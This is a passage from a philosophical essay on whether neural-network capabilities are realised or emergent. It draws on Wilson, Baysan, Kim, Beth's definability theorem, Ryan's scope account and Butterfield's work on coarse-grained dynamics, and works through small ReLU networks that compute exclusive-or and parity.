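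The contrast in necessitation relies on the distinction, introduced with supervenience, between metaphysical necessity, which has no possible exceptions, and necessity by the laws of nature. Baysan builds background conditions into a realiser, and these may include the laws of physics but not special laws that connect levels. If P and these conditions could all be present without Q, P does not realise Q. Philosophers who think that the laws of nature could not have been different will reject this contrast, because for them the two kinds of necessity coincide and nothing could meet the condition for emergence. Wilson also rejects it, on the ground that a strongly emergent feature might follow from its base with metaphysical necessity. Robert Howell argued in 2009 that such a feature would "pollute" its base, which would then no longer be properly physical.

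Wilson thinks the contrast in causal powers is the one that matters, and that any other contrast either follows from it or fails to distinguish emergence from realisation. Baysan is more cautious. He notes that one could accept both conditions in the last row and still find the other rows useful. He adds that the condition on realisation is the controversial one, since it is the principle of power inheritance that Noordhof, Pereboom and Gillett dispute.

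The logic is the same for every row. If P realises Q only when some condition holds, and Q is emergent from P only when that condition fails, then no property can be both realised by P and emergent from P. A property could still be neither, because it could meet the condition without P realising it.

A property can strongly supervene on a base without being realised by it or emergent relative to it. Suppose a base has just two members, being red and spherical, and being red and not spherical. Every red thing has one of these, and each guarantees that its bearer is red, so redness strongly supervenes on the base. Neither member realises redness, though, because Baysan and Shoemaker both deny that a conjunction realises its conjuncts. The complement definition would therefore make redness emergent relative to this base. But redness is not emergent by Baysan's third and fourth contrasts, because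 both members metaphysically necessitate it and have all its powers.

### Repairing the definition

The problem with redness comes from an odd choice of base. A rule can exclude that choice by barring B from containing properties that have to be built out of Q. Requiring instead that B be more fundamental than anything that depends on it would rule out all emergence, because Baysan requires an emergent property to be at least as fundamental as its base.

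We also need to say what dependence is, because without the dependence clause every unrelated property would be emergent. For example, the weights of a network do not realise the colour of the server's case, or the fact that seven is prime. Wilson's notion of dependence requires the higher-level thing to consist of the same matter as the lower-level one, and its features to supervene on the lower-level ones as a matter of natural law. Natural law is the right strength here, because requiring metaphysical necessity would exclude most strongly emergent properties from the start.

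The definition also needs a rule for identity. If a realiser must be more fundamental than what it realises, nothing can realise itself. A higher-level property that was identical to a complicated arrangement of properties in the base B would then be unrealised and so count as emergent relative to B, which is the opposite of what is intended. Properties in B, and arrangements of them, should count as neither realised nor emergent.

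The last choice is between "this part does not realise Q" and "nothing in B realises Q". The second reading is better because, as Wilson argues, a reductionist who starts with atoms is entitled to any number of atoms in atomic relations, however complex. The first reading makes exclusive-or emergent relative to h1 and also relative to h2, but it does the same for almost every other property of the network. For example, the sum network has nine adjustable numbers (six weights and three biases) and each of its units has only three, yet nobody would call having nine numbers emergent. Kim takes a similar example from a survey by Robert Van Gulick, in which a bronze statue has a mass of one kilogram and none of its parts has that mass.

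With these repairs, the definition becomes:

> Let B be a set of lower-level properties and relations, none of which is built out of Q, and let B+ contain B and every arrangement of its members. Q is emergent relative to B if and only if
> (1) Q is not in B+;
> (2) Q depends on B, meaning that, by the laws of nature, whatever has Q has some property in B+ that guarantees Q; and
> (3) no member of B+ realises Q, either alone or together with other members.

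This is an acceptable relation between a property and a stated base. But clause (3) makes the definition depend on what realisation is, which is disputed. On the subset account, a property that satisfies the definition normally either has a power that its base lacks or has no powers at all. On other accounts, satisfying the definition might require something quite different.

### Can a realised property have new powers?

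Some philosophers deny that realisation and emergence exclude one another. On Gillett's account of what realises a diamond's hardness, hardness has a power that none of its realisers has. Yates points out that if Gillett is right, Wilson's strong schema, read literally, might make hardness strongly emergent. The sum network's capability would be strongly emergent for the same reason.

Yates therefore rewrites the schema. A feature F of an object is strongly emergent from lower-level features of the object or its parts only if the object has some power in virtue of F but not in virtue of those lower-level features. A diamond cuts glass in virtue of its lattice, so its hardness no longer qualifies, and neither does exclusive-or. Wilson gets the same result by holding that P belongs to the whole configuration rather than to a single component.

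Gillett argues that physicalists who take mental properties to be realised but irreducible are committed to a kind of strong emergence, including some influence of the whole on its parts. On this view, a property could be both realised and strongly emergent, so learning that a base realises it would not settle whether it is emergent.

Yates offers a worked example. A water molecule has an oxygen atom in the middle and two hydrogen atoms at an angle of 104.5°. Each bond between oxygen and hydrogen has a dipole moment, which measures the separation of positive and negative charge. For the whole molecule,

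μ = 2 · μ_OH · cos(θ/2)

where μ_OH is the dipole moment of one bond, about 1.5 debye, and θ is the angle between the bonds. This gives 1.84 debye. If the molecule were straight, as carbon dioxide is, the two bonds would cancel out and the total would be zero. The bent shape therefore helps to give water its power to line up with an electric field, which microwave ovens exploit.

The distances between the atoms realise this shape. Yates argues that if the shape inherited its powers from the distances, we should be able to calculate the dipole moment from the distances without mentioning the shape. The hydrogen atoms, for instance, are 1.58 bond lengths apart. But to use this number we have to work out a ratio between two sides of a triangle, and that ratio is cos(θ/2) in another form. Yates concludes that the shape has a power its realisers lack. Water's geometry would then be both realised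 and strongly emergent, even though we can deduce it from basic physics.

Wilson replies that an explanation can need an intermediate step even if that step adds no new power. This is convincing, because someone who knows the distances and the bond dipoles already has everything needed to get the answer, whatever they call the intermediate quantities.

We can construct a similar case in the sum network. If we plot the activations of h1 and h2 as points, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) land on (0, 0) and (2, 1), and the other two inputs both land on (1, 0). The output unit can only separate points with a straight line, and it succeeds because (1, 0) does not lie on the line segment between the other two points. By Yates's reasoning, this arrangement would have a power of its own, whereas by Wilson's it would be a step between the weights and the output. Exclusive-or would not be emergent in either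 case. Yates accepts that properties defined by a causal role get their powers from their realisers, and a capability is a property of that sort.

David Chalmers uses the words differently again. According to Baysan, Chalmers's 2006 paper defines something as strongly emergent if nobody could explain it even in principle, and as weakly emergent if technical or practical difficulties prevent an explanation. Anything that can't be explained in principle can't be explained in practice either, so on these definitions anything strongly emergent is also weakly emergent. A realised property can also be weakly emergent, if the calculation that would explain it is too long for anyone to follow. Wilson objects to defining strong emergence by failures of explanation, because such failures also occur in artificial systems that plainly contain no new powers.

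*Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* goes further and argues that emergence is logically independent of both reduction and supervenience. In that sense of the word, clause (2) of the repaired definition would be wrong as well as clause (3). The complement definition may still be coherent, but it captures only one of several uses of "emergent", and it needs an account of realisation on which realised properties bring no new powers.

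### The collapse problem

Even on such an account, it is hard to see how anything could satisfy the definition. Baysan's argument for power inheritance relies only on a lawful connection between Q and its base P, and emergent properties have such a connection too. So any supposedly new power of Q seems to be one that P already had. Elanor Taylor called this the "collapse" objection in 2015. If it succeeds, no property could have a power its base lacks.

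Shoemaker's *Kim on Emergence* (2002) in effect builds the collapse into its account of emergence. On this account, emergence requires the smallest physical things to have two sorts of powers. "Micro-manifest" powers account for how these things behave in ordinary combinations, while "micro-latent" powers take effect only in special, emergence-producing combinations. A structure specified by the manifest powers alone then determines an emergent structure specified partly by the latent ones. The apparently new power of the whole thus comes from powers its parts had even when they were separate.

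Suppose that whenever both hidden units in the sum network are active, y is 5 instead of 0 on every computer, although nothing in the program adds 5. An emergentist could say that the pair of units has a new power. Someone who follows Shoemaker could say that each unit always had a latent power to raise the total when the other is also active. Both descriptions fit the same observations, so no experiment on the network would decide between them.

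Wilson lists four replies to the collapse objection, which she and Baysan developed in 2017:

- The base has the new power only indirectly, by giving rise to Q, whereas Q has it directly.
- The base has only a "lightweight" disposition, roughly the bare fact that the effect would follow, and Q has a "heavyweight" one.
- The emergent feature brings a new object with it, and the power belongs to that object.
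- A power is new relative to a stated set of fundamental interactions.

The last reply comes from Wilson's own theory of strong emergence and is the most useful one for a definition relative to a base. A magnet has the power to attract a pin because of electromagnetism, not gravity. Similarly, Wilson says, a power can be new relative to the purely physical interactions, even though the base inherits it relative to the set of all interactions. In the imaginary network, the jump to 5 is new relative to the operations in the program, but not relative to a longer list that includes the rule "add 5 when both units are active".

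So the complement definition survives the collapse problem if B includes a list of laws that we fix before we look at Q. The list must also exclude laws whose only content is that Q appears when P does, or we could absorb any property into any base. This makes emergence more openly relative than many emergentists would like, but it gives evidence a role. Wilson notes that physicists posited the weak nuclear interaction because beta decay, a form of radioactivity, appeared to violate conservation laws. She takes this as a precedent for discovering an interaction that appears only in complex things, since an atomic nucleus is complex.

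### Which side do capabilities fall on?

For a trained network, we can write down the list of laws in advance. The architecture, weights, software and rule for reading the output specify every operation that turns an input into an answer. If the rule picks words partly at random, they specify only the probability of each answer. Kim allows for this kind of dependence, in which the base fixes only the chance that a property appears.

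A behavioural capability is defined only in terms of inputs, outputs, conditions of use and a standard of success. We could in principle find out whether a network has it by calculating the outputs for the relevant inputs and comparing them with the standard. This calculation uses no law linking two levels. The definition of the capability corresponds to Kim's first step, the network's structure is the realiser in his second, and the arithmetic is the theory in his third. Comparing causal powers gives the same result, because a power to answer a question correctly under the stated conditions is a power of the network's whole structure under those conditions. Harding and Sharadin also require that the model be "trying", but this makes no difference if we apply their behavioural test for it, because the test depends only on how outputs change with inputs.

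So the network's structure and conditions of use realise every behavioural capability it has, including exclusive-or, translation, proving theorems and printing the same letter forever. Under the complement definition, none of them is emergent. The definition is clear enough to apply, but it can't capture the distinction people make when they call some of a network's capabilities emergent and others not.

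Nonlinearity doesn't change this. Wilson recounts that Mill, Broad and others reasonably took failures of additivity and prediction as signs of something fundamentally new. Scientists later discovered and built complex systems that are nonlinear and hard to predict but clearly involve no new powers or laws. A ReLU makes a network nonlinear, but it is still one of the operations on the list.

Some abilities look like exceptions because success at them depends on facts about the outside world. Suppose a saved model can name the current prime minister of a country, and then the government changes. The model has lost the ability, although its weights are the same. The ability therefore does not supervene on the weights, so relative to them it fails clause (2) and is neither realised nor emergent. If we add the relevant facts about the world to the base, the base realises this ability like the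 others. Likewise, the base for an ability to persuade people has to include those people.

Kim considers conscious experiences, such as the feel of pain, the most promising candidates for emergent properties, because he doubts that we can define them by what they do. He thinks we can define perception, information processing and reasoning in this way, and so finds it plausible that machines can have these capacities. Wilson thinks the best-known arguments that conscious experiences are emergent fail. But even if Kim is right, having such experiences would not give a network an emergent capability, as long as "capability" refers to what a model can reliably do.

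A behavioural capability would be strongly emergent only if the running network reliably gave the right answer while someone who correctly carried out every listed operation, using the same weights, input and random numbers, got a wrong one. A small discrepancy would not be enough, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can affect the last digits. The base should therefore specify both the rounding and the order. The engineers would also have to rule out faulty chips and software errors. If the difference remained, appeared only in networks with a certain organisation, and followed no law already on the list, it would be evidence of a new power. A surprising answer from a large model is not such evidence, because doing the same arithmetic again produces the same answer.

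## Can a capability be defined in the terms of the components that fix it?

A network's weights and conditions of use settle which behavioural capabilities it has. It is a further question whether we can define those capabilities in terms of the weights. For exclusive-or, we can. Consider every network with the layout of the sum network. Its nine adjustable numbers are the weights a1, b1, a2 and b2 on the inputs, the hidden units' biases c1 and c2, the output weights u1 and u2, and the output bias d. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the network computes exclusive-or exactly when all four of these conditions hold:

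u1·ReLU(c1) + u2·ReLU(c2) + d ≤ 0.5

u1·ReLU(b1 + c1) + u2·ReLU(b2 + c2) + d > 0.5

u1·ReLU(a1 + c1) + u2·ReLU(a2 + c2) + d > 0.5

u1·ReLU(a1 + b1 + c1) + u2·ReLU(a2 + b2 + c2) + d ≤ 0.5

Each line is one row of the truth table, written in terms of the weights. The sum network satisfies all four lines, as do the difference network, the version with −2.1 in place of −2, and infinitely many others. So a capability can have a short definition even when infinitely many different networks have it.

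### Two kinds of definition

Logicians would call the four conditions an explicit definition. van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, gives the general form. Let T be a theory whose vocabulary consists of some terms L and one extra predicate P. An explicit definition of P is a formula φ that uses only L, such that T implies:

> For every x, P(x) if and only if φ(x).

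T defines P implicitly if L determines what P applies to, whether or not anyone has a formula for P. More exactly, if two models of T (structures in which every sentence of T is true) have the same objects and agree on L, they must also agree on P. This is close to supervenience, as van Benthem points out, because P cannot differ without a difference in L.

It also gives us Padoa's method for proving that P cannot be defined in terms of L, which is to find two models of T that agree on L but differ on P. For example, the sum network's two hidden units can also be part of a network that computes "or", so no formula about the hidden units alone defines the capability for exclusive-or.

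### Beth's theorem

If P has an explicit definition in L, then L determines what P applies to. In 1953 the logician Evert Beth proved the converse for first-order theories, whose formulas are finite and use "every" and "some" only for objects, not for sets or properties. If L determines what P applies to in every model of such a theory, some formula in L defines P.

One proof uses a theorem that William Craig published in 1957. If one formula implies another, there is a formula between them that uses only the vocabulary they share. ten Cate and Comer (2025), in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, give an example. If there is a cat, and every cat is big and green, then something big is a cat or a dog. The intermediate step "something is a big cat" leaves out both "green" and "dog". Beth's theorem then follows in four steps:

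1. Write T twice, once with P and once with a new predicate P′ in its place. If L settles P, the two versions together imply that P and P′ apply to the same things.
2. So, for any object c, "T(P) and P(c)" implies "if T(P′), then P′(c)".
3. These two sentences share only L and c, so by Craig's theorem there is a formula φ(c) between them in that vocabulary.
4. By the first implication, T guarantees that whatever has P satisfies φ. By the second, with P′ renamed P, T guarantees that whatever satisfies φ has P. So φ defines P.

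This treats T as a single sentence. If T has infinitely many axioms, we also need the compactness theorem, which ensures that finitely many of them are enough.

Hellman and Thompson's *Physicalism* (1975) brought the theorem into the debate about supervenience. Many philosophers at the time hoped that mental properties could depend on physical ones without being definable in physical terms. If infinitely many physical states could realise pain, the only physical definition might be an infinitely long list of those states joined by "or".

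The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield argues in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* that Beth's theorem often closes this gap. He takes reduction to be the deduction of one theory from another with the help of definitions, and supervenience to be the same thing with infinitely long definitions allowed. Under the theorem's conditions, a finite definition exists whenever supervenience holds, so supervenience implies reduction. The definition might be a billion pages long, too long for anyone to read. Butterfield points out that, if such lengths are allowed, nobody can be so sure that the beauty of a picture has no physical definition.

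### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem requires L to fix P in every model of T, including models that scientists would never consider. First-order theories of arithmetic, for example, have non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Hellman and Thompson think it reasonable to exclude such models, and L can then fix P even if P cannot be defined in terms of L.

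Their main example is truth in arithmetic. Each arithmetical sentence gets a code number, and the predicate Tr applies to the codes of the true ones. The ordinary meanings of "zero", "successor", "plus" and "times" fix which numbers Tr applies to, but Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines Tr. This doesn't contradict Beth's theorem, because the arithmetical terms don't fix Tr in the non-standard models. Butterfield accepts the example but doesn't find Tr novel, so he counts it as supervenience without reduction or emergence.

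Beth's theorem also fails if only finite structures count. ten Cate and Comer note that Craig's theorem fails there, which undermines the proof above. A simple counterexample to Beth's theorem uses a row of objects in which the first has P, and each later one has P exactly when the one before it lacks P. In any finite row, the order determines that P applies to exactly the odd-numbered places. But no first-order formula about the order picks out the odd places in finite rows of every length. If one did, we could use it to express whether the last place is odd, and so whether the length is odd. That is impossible because any first-order statement about order is either true in all sufficiently long finite rows or false in all of them. Some infinite rows contain objects with infinitely many others before them, and there the alternation could go either way, so the order doesn't determine P across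 all models.

This could matter for a capability that we want to define across networks of every size, such as telling whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, but it doesn't matter for a single architecture. If each of the sum network's nine numbers takes up 16 bits, the network has 2^144 possible settings, or about 2 × 10^43. *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (2025) explains that propositional logic, which deals with combinations of true-or-false statements such as "bit 7 is 1", also has the property that Beth proved for first-order logic. We hardly need the theorem here, because a list of the settings that compute exclusive-or would already be an explicit definition.

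### Defining the ability to add

Now consider adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99, which can form 10,000 ordered pairs. Fix the wording of the prompt, and have the model always pick its highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word) so that chance plays no part. Let out(w, a, b) be the answer that a model of some fixed architecture with weights w gives for a and b. Then:

> A model with weights w adds with at least 90% accuracy if and only if out(w, a, b) = a + b for at least 9,000 of the 10,000 pairs.

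This is an explicit definition in terms of weights, because "out" abbreviates the arithmetic of the forward passes. It covers every possible setting of the weights, so its truth doesn't depend on which models happen to have been trained.

The threshold excludes some obvious failures. A model that always answers 99 is right on 100 pairs, and a model that adds correctly but never carries from the units to the tens is right on 5,500. But a model that fails only when the first number is 90 or more is right on exactly 9,000, so it qualifies, as does a model with as many errors scattered at random. A model with a stored table of answers also qualifies.

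So the logician would say that we can define the ability to add in terms of the weights. But the definition is disappointing because it contains the expression "a + b" and doesn't explain how any model adds.

### Should a definition do more?

Replacing "a + b" with a list of the 10,000 correct answers would make the condition harder to read without changing which models meet it. In any case, addition already belongs to the lower-level vocabulary, since a forward pass consists largely of multiplying and adding numbers.

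Translation is different because "a good translation" is not an arithmetical term. Translating French well depends on what French words mean, which is a fact outside the network, as is the name of the current prime minister. By Padoa's method, the weights alone therefore can't define this ability. The weights can define it when combined with a list of acceptable translations for each test sentence, but whoever supplies the list has to know French. Banning task vocabulary would achieve little, because a long enough list can always replace the banned words.

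It is also hard to require a short definition, because length depends on notation. The definition of adding takes one line only because "out" abbreviates so much. A model with a billion weights needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the full calculation for all 10,000 prompts would contain at least 2 × 10^13 operations. Butterfield makes a similar point about physics, where compact notation such as Leibniz's dy/dx keeps many definitions manageable. Limiting the resources a definition can use may even make an explicit definition impossible. According to *Finite-variable logics do not have weak Beth definability property* (2014), a theory and an implicit definition may need only n variables even though every equivalent explicit definition needs more than n. Ian Hodkinson proved that the number of extra variables can be as large as we like.

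Ernest Nagel, whose 1961 account of reduction Butterfield largely defends, had a better reason to reject some definitions. He required the defining formula to play a role in the lower-level theory, which rules out a jumble of unrelated cases joined by "or". In 1999 Elliott Sober replied that a derivation "peppered with the word 'or'" can still explain a law, and Butterfield thinks this reply is decisive. Sober's reply works well for exclusive-or if the cases are "the hidden units work on x1 + x2" and "the hidden units work on x1 − x2", because each case gives a clear explanation, but much less well for a bare list of weight settings, which doesn't show what the settings have in common.

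It seems better to define adding in a way that covers every method, and to ask for a mechanism when explaining how a particular model adds. A definition that required one mechanism, such as a circuit that adds the units and carries to the tens, would wrongly exclude models that add in some other way. If the definition listed every mechanism, the only feature they shared might be that they add. Someone interested in one method can define a narrower capability, such as adding by carrying.

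### Emergence as definability

Most accounts connect emergence with some failure of definition or deduction. Broad considered a property emergent if nobody could deduce it from the parts, and Butterfield takes "novel" to mean something like "not definable from the comparison class". Cooper (2011), in *Definability in the Real Universe*, instead identifies emergent phenomena with physical expressions of relations that are definable over a lower-level structure.

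One of Cooper's examples concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that follow simple rules one step at a time. Anyone can check whether a machine stops at a given step. But Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every machine, whether there is *some* step at which it stops. Stopping is therefore definable in terms of individual steps, by adding one quantifier ("there is some step"), but not computable from them in general. Cooper says we can view the set of cases in which a machine stops as an emergent phenomenon.

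Cooper finds a similar idea in a test for emergence that Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed in 1999. A designer describes local interactions in one language, and an observer describes the overall behaviour in another. The behaviour is emergent if the observer knows the design but is still surprised. Cooper thinks the difference between the languages matters more than the surprise, and that the second language may just be the first with quantifiers added.

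Cooper also connects definability with symmetry. An automorphism rearranges the objects in a structure but preserves all its basic relations, and therefore every relation definable from them. In the difference network, for example, swapping x1 with x2 and h1 with h2 leaves the wiring unchanged, so no formula about the wiring alone picks out h1 rather than h2. The swap also preserves the condition that exactly one input is on. Cooper takes this kind of invariance to suggest why emergent patterns are robust.

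He anticipates the objection that quantifiers exist only in the minds of logicians, and replies that "some" corresponds to projection, as when an object throws a shadow. The analogy is attractive, but it is not evidence that nature computes this way.

For networks, the bigger problem is that too many properties are definable. If definability were enough for emergence, having nine adjustable numbers would be an emergent property of the sum network. Requiring the definition to include a quantifier barely helps, because "at least 9,000 of the 10,000 pairs" includes one, yet we can test whether it holds by checking every pair. Cooper's account would be more interesting if applied to pairs of numbers of any length and to a model that could write forever. For the capabilities people test, Cooper's account makes nearly all of them emergent, whereas the complement definition made none of them emergent.

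### Which lower-level vocabulary?

To say that components fix a capability, we have to choose a vocabulary for describing them. That choice affects whether the capability can be defined in those terms and what we would learn from the definition.

| Vocabulary | What a description needs in order to fix the ability to add | What the definition would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | The contents of memory, and the code by which voltages stand for numbers | Different for each kind of chip |
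| Weights | The architecture, the prompt and the rule for reading the output | The condition on 9,000 pairs |
| Neurons | Their activations for every prompt, and their connections to the output | A condition on the last layer |
| Learned features | Their effects on the output, and whatever activity they leave out | Short, but circular if one feature is labelled "the sum" |
| Circuits | Every circuit that affects the answers, and how the circuits interact | A list of methods |

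Learned features and circuits are the most informative vocabularies, but also the most likely to be incomplete. Two networks could agree on every feature that researchers have labelled and still give different answers because their unlabelled activity differs. By Padoa's method, the labelled features would then not define the capability. Kelly notes in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that even the most detailed circuit studies leave substantial parts of the computation unexplained.

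Kelly uses David Marr's 1982 distinction between three levels of explanation to discuss which vocabulary to choose. The computational level covers the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level covers how a physical system carries them out. Kelly thinks we know that language models predict the next token and what hardware and matrix multiplications they use, but that we know little about the algorithmic level. He finds that none of the usual descriptions fills this gap. Calling a model a predictor of text describes the aim of its training but not the structures that training produced. A catalogue of circuits doesn't explain the whole system, and comparisons with human thought don't provide a mechanism.

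For a single capability, the computational level is the task. The sum and difference networks perform the same task with different algorithms. The definition of adding links the task directly to the weights and skips the algorithm, which is why it explains so little. Still, the weights and conditions of use determine every answer, and therefore whether the model adds. Kelly takes Marr to have shown that knowing the implementation does not determine the algorithm, and that knowing the algorithm does not determine the task. This is right about what people can readily work out, but not about what the weights and conditions of use determine.

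### Scope instead of level

Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, thinks we should stop defining emergence by levels, because we identify levels by the emergent properties found at them, which makes the definition circular. He instead uses scope, the set of components and moments that a description covers, and resolution, the finest difference it records. A macrostate has a wider scope than a microstate, a coarser resolution, or both. A property is emergent if it is present in the macrostate but not in the microstate.

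If the two descriptions differ only in resolution, each detailed state maps to a coarse one, and anyone with the detailed description can apply that map and test for the property. Because the property was already present in the detailed description, Ryan calls it only weakly emergent and attributes its apparent novelty to a limitation of the observer.

Widening the scope to include more components can introduce a new property. A Möbius strip, a band with a half twist, has only one side, but if we cut out any section, the rest has two. Ryan calls the smallest set of components that has a property that property's minimal macrostate.

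We can describe the same whole network at different resolutions, as weights, neurons or a complete set of circuits. On Ryan's account, changing the resolution never makes a capability more than weakly emergent. Moving from one hidden unit to the whole network changes the scope. Without h2, the sum network computes "or", and without h1, its output always counts as 0. Exclusive-or needs both units, so it is a novel emergent property of the whole network.

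Ryan's definition requires only that an emergent property be absent from the narrower description, so it gives a definite answer that doesn't depend on anyone's surprise. But it also counts having nine adjustable numbers as an emergent property of the network, since no smaller part has nine. Ryan argues that sums and averages can't produce emergent properties, but this doesn't follow from his definition.

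In a large model, the minimal macrostate also depends on how we define the capability. A model that gets 95% of additions right could lose some components and still score 90%. If two components can stand in for each other, there may be more than one minimal set, as Ryan allows.

Because scope includes time, a capability can also extend over several steps of computation. A language model that writes out its working before it answers uses many forward passes, and its ability to add long numbers this way may belong to the whole sequence of passes rather than to any single one.

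## What changes when the thing realised is a process and not a state?

If a capability needs several steps of computation, exercising it is a process with earlier and later parts. The standard definitions of realisation and emergence are synchronic, meaning they relate properties of one thing at one time. In Kim's definition of supervenience, a thing has the base property at the same time as it has the higher one, and both of Wilson's schemas concern dependence at a time. Sartenaer and Baysan (2021), in *Non-standard approaches to emergence*, call simultaneity a "canonical requirement" on emergence and describe recent diachronic accounts that drop it.

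The requirement is newer than the study of emergence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill's account was dynamical and concerned causes and their effects. In his example, an acid and a base react to produce a salt and water. Later philosophers turned to a non-causal relation between an emergent feature and the conditions that accompany it.

Synchronic definitions are a little awkward even for a single forward pass. When h1 and h2 in the sum network are computed, the output unit has not yet added them, and by the time it has, the computer may have overwritten the inputs. This caused no trouble earlier because the thing realised was a capability, which the network has throughout the pass. The difficulty is easier to see when the computation takes more than one pass.

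### Parity in two passes

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The exclusive-or network has only two inputs, but it can find the parity of three bits if we run it twice. The first pass takes the first two bits. A loop then reads the output as 0 or 1, using the threshold of 0.5, and feeds it back as one input while the third bit arrives as the other. For the bits 1, 0 and 1, the sum network does this:

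| Pass | First input | Second input | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (first bit) | 0 (second bit) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 (fed back) | 1 (third bit) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 0, which is right because the string has two 1s. The method works for all eight three-bit strings because the exclusive-or of a string's parity and a new bit is the parity of the longer string. With more passes, it works for longer strings too.

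Suppose the third bit arrives only after the system has discarded the first two. Then the system never holds all three bits at once, and neither pass computes three-bit parity. The second pass only computes exclusive-or again, and it receives 1 and 1 whether the string was 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1.

Whether anything realises the capability for three-bit parity therefore depends on what the base includes. If the base contains only the network and one pass, nothing realises the capability. It isn't emergent relative to that base either, because the base doesn't guarantee it, since a network without a loop lacks the capability. If the base also includes the loop, with the memory that holds the output and the signal to stop after two passes, the structure of the whole system realises the capability, and we can explain how with ordinary arithmetic.

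On Ryan's account, parity would be a novel emergent property of the two-pass description, because widening the scope in time introduces a property that one pass lacks. This verdict is clear but too easy to reach. The loop is a relation among the system's parts or between the system and its environment, and Sartenaer warns in *Sixteen Years Later* that emergence will be everywhere if we forbid reductionists to mention such relations.

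### Which instant's powers?

On the subset account, a realiser must have all the causal powers of what it realises. If it realises a process, we have to ask when the realiser must have those powers. After the first two bits of 1, 0, 1, the stored value is 1, so the system will answer 1 if the next bit is 0, and 0 if the next bit is 1. If the string had begun with 0, 0, the stored value would be 0 and the system would have the opposite powers. Neither stored value, nor the final output of 0, gives the system the power to turn three bits into their parity.

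We can avoid most of this problem by distinguishing the capability from its exercise. Before any bits arrive, the network with its loop already has the power to produce the parity of three bits if they arrive one after another. Similarly, an alarm clock set for seven already has the power at midnight to ring at seven. Exercising such a power takes time, but the network or clock has it beforehand because of its structure at that time. So on the subset account, we can still compare the capability's powers with those of the structure at a single moment.

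The run as a whole has properties that no momentary state has, such as taking two passes and reaching 1 before it reaches 0. It is hard to see how a momentary state could realise those properties.

### Writing one token at a time

Language models generate text in a similar loop. A forward pass scores every possible next token, a rule selects one, and the program adds it to the text for the next pass. Unlike the parity loop, this one usually keeps its earlier inputs, so the last pass can use the whole question and any intermediate reasoning. But a model has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. Writing out intermediate reasoning can make a longer sequence possible, because a later pass can start from a result that earlier passes added to the text.

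Suppose a model finds the parity of a long string by writing the running parity after each bit. Each step requires only the exclusive-or of the last value written and the next bit. If each step has a 1% chance of error, and the errors are independent, then the final answer is right whenever the number of errors is even. The probability of this after n steps is:

(1 + 0.98^n) / 2

The chance of a correct final result is about 91% for ten steps but only 57% for a hundred, which is little better than a coin toss. If having a capability means succeeding at least 90% of the time, the model can do one step or ten, but not a hundred. So a capability of the loop can be absent even when every step is reliable. We can still calculate the loop's reliability from that of its steps, once we know how they combine.

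A model that writes out its working might compute the answer in its first pass and then write steps that make no difference to it. One test is to change a written value and let the model continue. In the parity loop, changing the stored 1 to 0 changes the final answer from 0 to 1, so the stored value is part of how the system gets its answer. If no such change affected a language model's answers, we would have some reason to leave the written steps out of the realiser, but not a conclusive one, because the model might correct an altered value on a later pass.

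### When a coarse description has a rule of its own

A higher-level description of a process leaves out detail at every moment. It may or may not retain enough to determine what happens next. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, gives a general framework for this. Let F be the rule that takes each detailed state to the next one, and let π be a coarse-graining, which assigns each detailed state s to a coarse state π(s). The coarse description has a deterministic rule G of its own if, for every s,

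π(F(s)) = G(π(s))

In other words, we get the same result whether we run the system for one step and then drop the detail, or drop the detail first and then apply G. Mathematicians say that coarse-graining and the dynamics commute, and Butterfield says that the two dynamics "mesh".

Counting the 1s in a sequence is a simple example, with one rule F for a new 0 and another for a new 1. The detailed state is the number of 1s so far, and the coarse states are "even" and "odd". The condition holds because a new 1 always switches the coarse state and a new 0 never does. If the coarse states are instead "fewer than two" and "two or more", the condition fails, because a new 1 takes a count of 0 to 1, which is still fewer than two, but takes a count of 1 to 2.

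A system with four states can fail in the same way without any inputs. Suppose states 1 and 2 form the coarse state A, and states 3 and 4 form B. Let F(1) = 1, F(2) = 3, and F(3) = F(4) = 4. At every moment, the system's detailed state realises its coarse state. But from A, the system stays in A if its detailed state is 1 and moves to B if it is 2, so no function G of the coarse state alone can give the next coarse state.

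If the system is equally likely to start in state 1 or state 2, someone who can observe only A and B has an even chance of seeing A turn into B at the first step. If A remains after that step, the detailed state must be 1, and A will last forever. The coarse process therefore looks random, and its future seems to depend on its past as well as its present, although F is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

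Under the complement definition, the process "A, then B" would be emergent. It depends on the base, because F and a start in state 2 guarantee it. But on a synchronic account no momentary state realises it, since state 2 is gone by the time the system reaches B. We also can't derive the process from its coarse stages, because A alone doesn't lead to B. Yet nothing new has appeared, since we have only put states 1 and 2 under one label.

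Butterfield agrees that a failure to mesh need not be mysterious. His main example is the pilot-wave theory, an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which particles have definite positions and everything evolves deterministically. If we ignore the positions and follow only the quantum state, it seems to change at random, but the theory explains both the changes and their probabilities. He also stresses how often meshing succeeds. The equations for fluid flow and diffusion are coarse rules that result from the behaviour of particles, if we allow that the meshing may be temporary and have a small class of exceptions.

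The exclusive-or network can fail the condition too. If the sum network's output weight is −1.5 instead of −2, one pass still computes exclusive-or. The failure can arise when the loop feeds back y itself, without first turning it into 0 or 1, and the system receives four 1s in a row.

| Pass | First input | New bit | y | Counts as | Correct parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (first bit) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
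| 2 | 0.5 (fed back) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 (fed back) | 1 | 0.625 | 1 | 0 |

The third answer is wrong. Stored values of 1 and 0.75 both count as 1, but when the next bit is 1 they lead to 0.5 and 0.625, which count differently. Knowing that the stored value counts as 1 and that the next bit is 1 is therefore not enough to determine what the next stored value will count as, and a network that can compute exclusive-or fails to compute parity in this loop.

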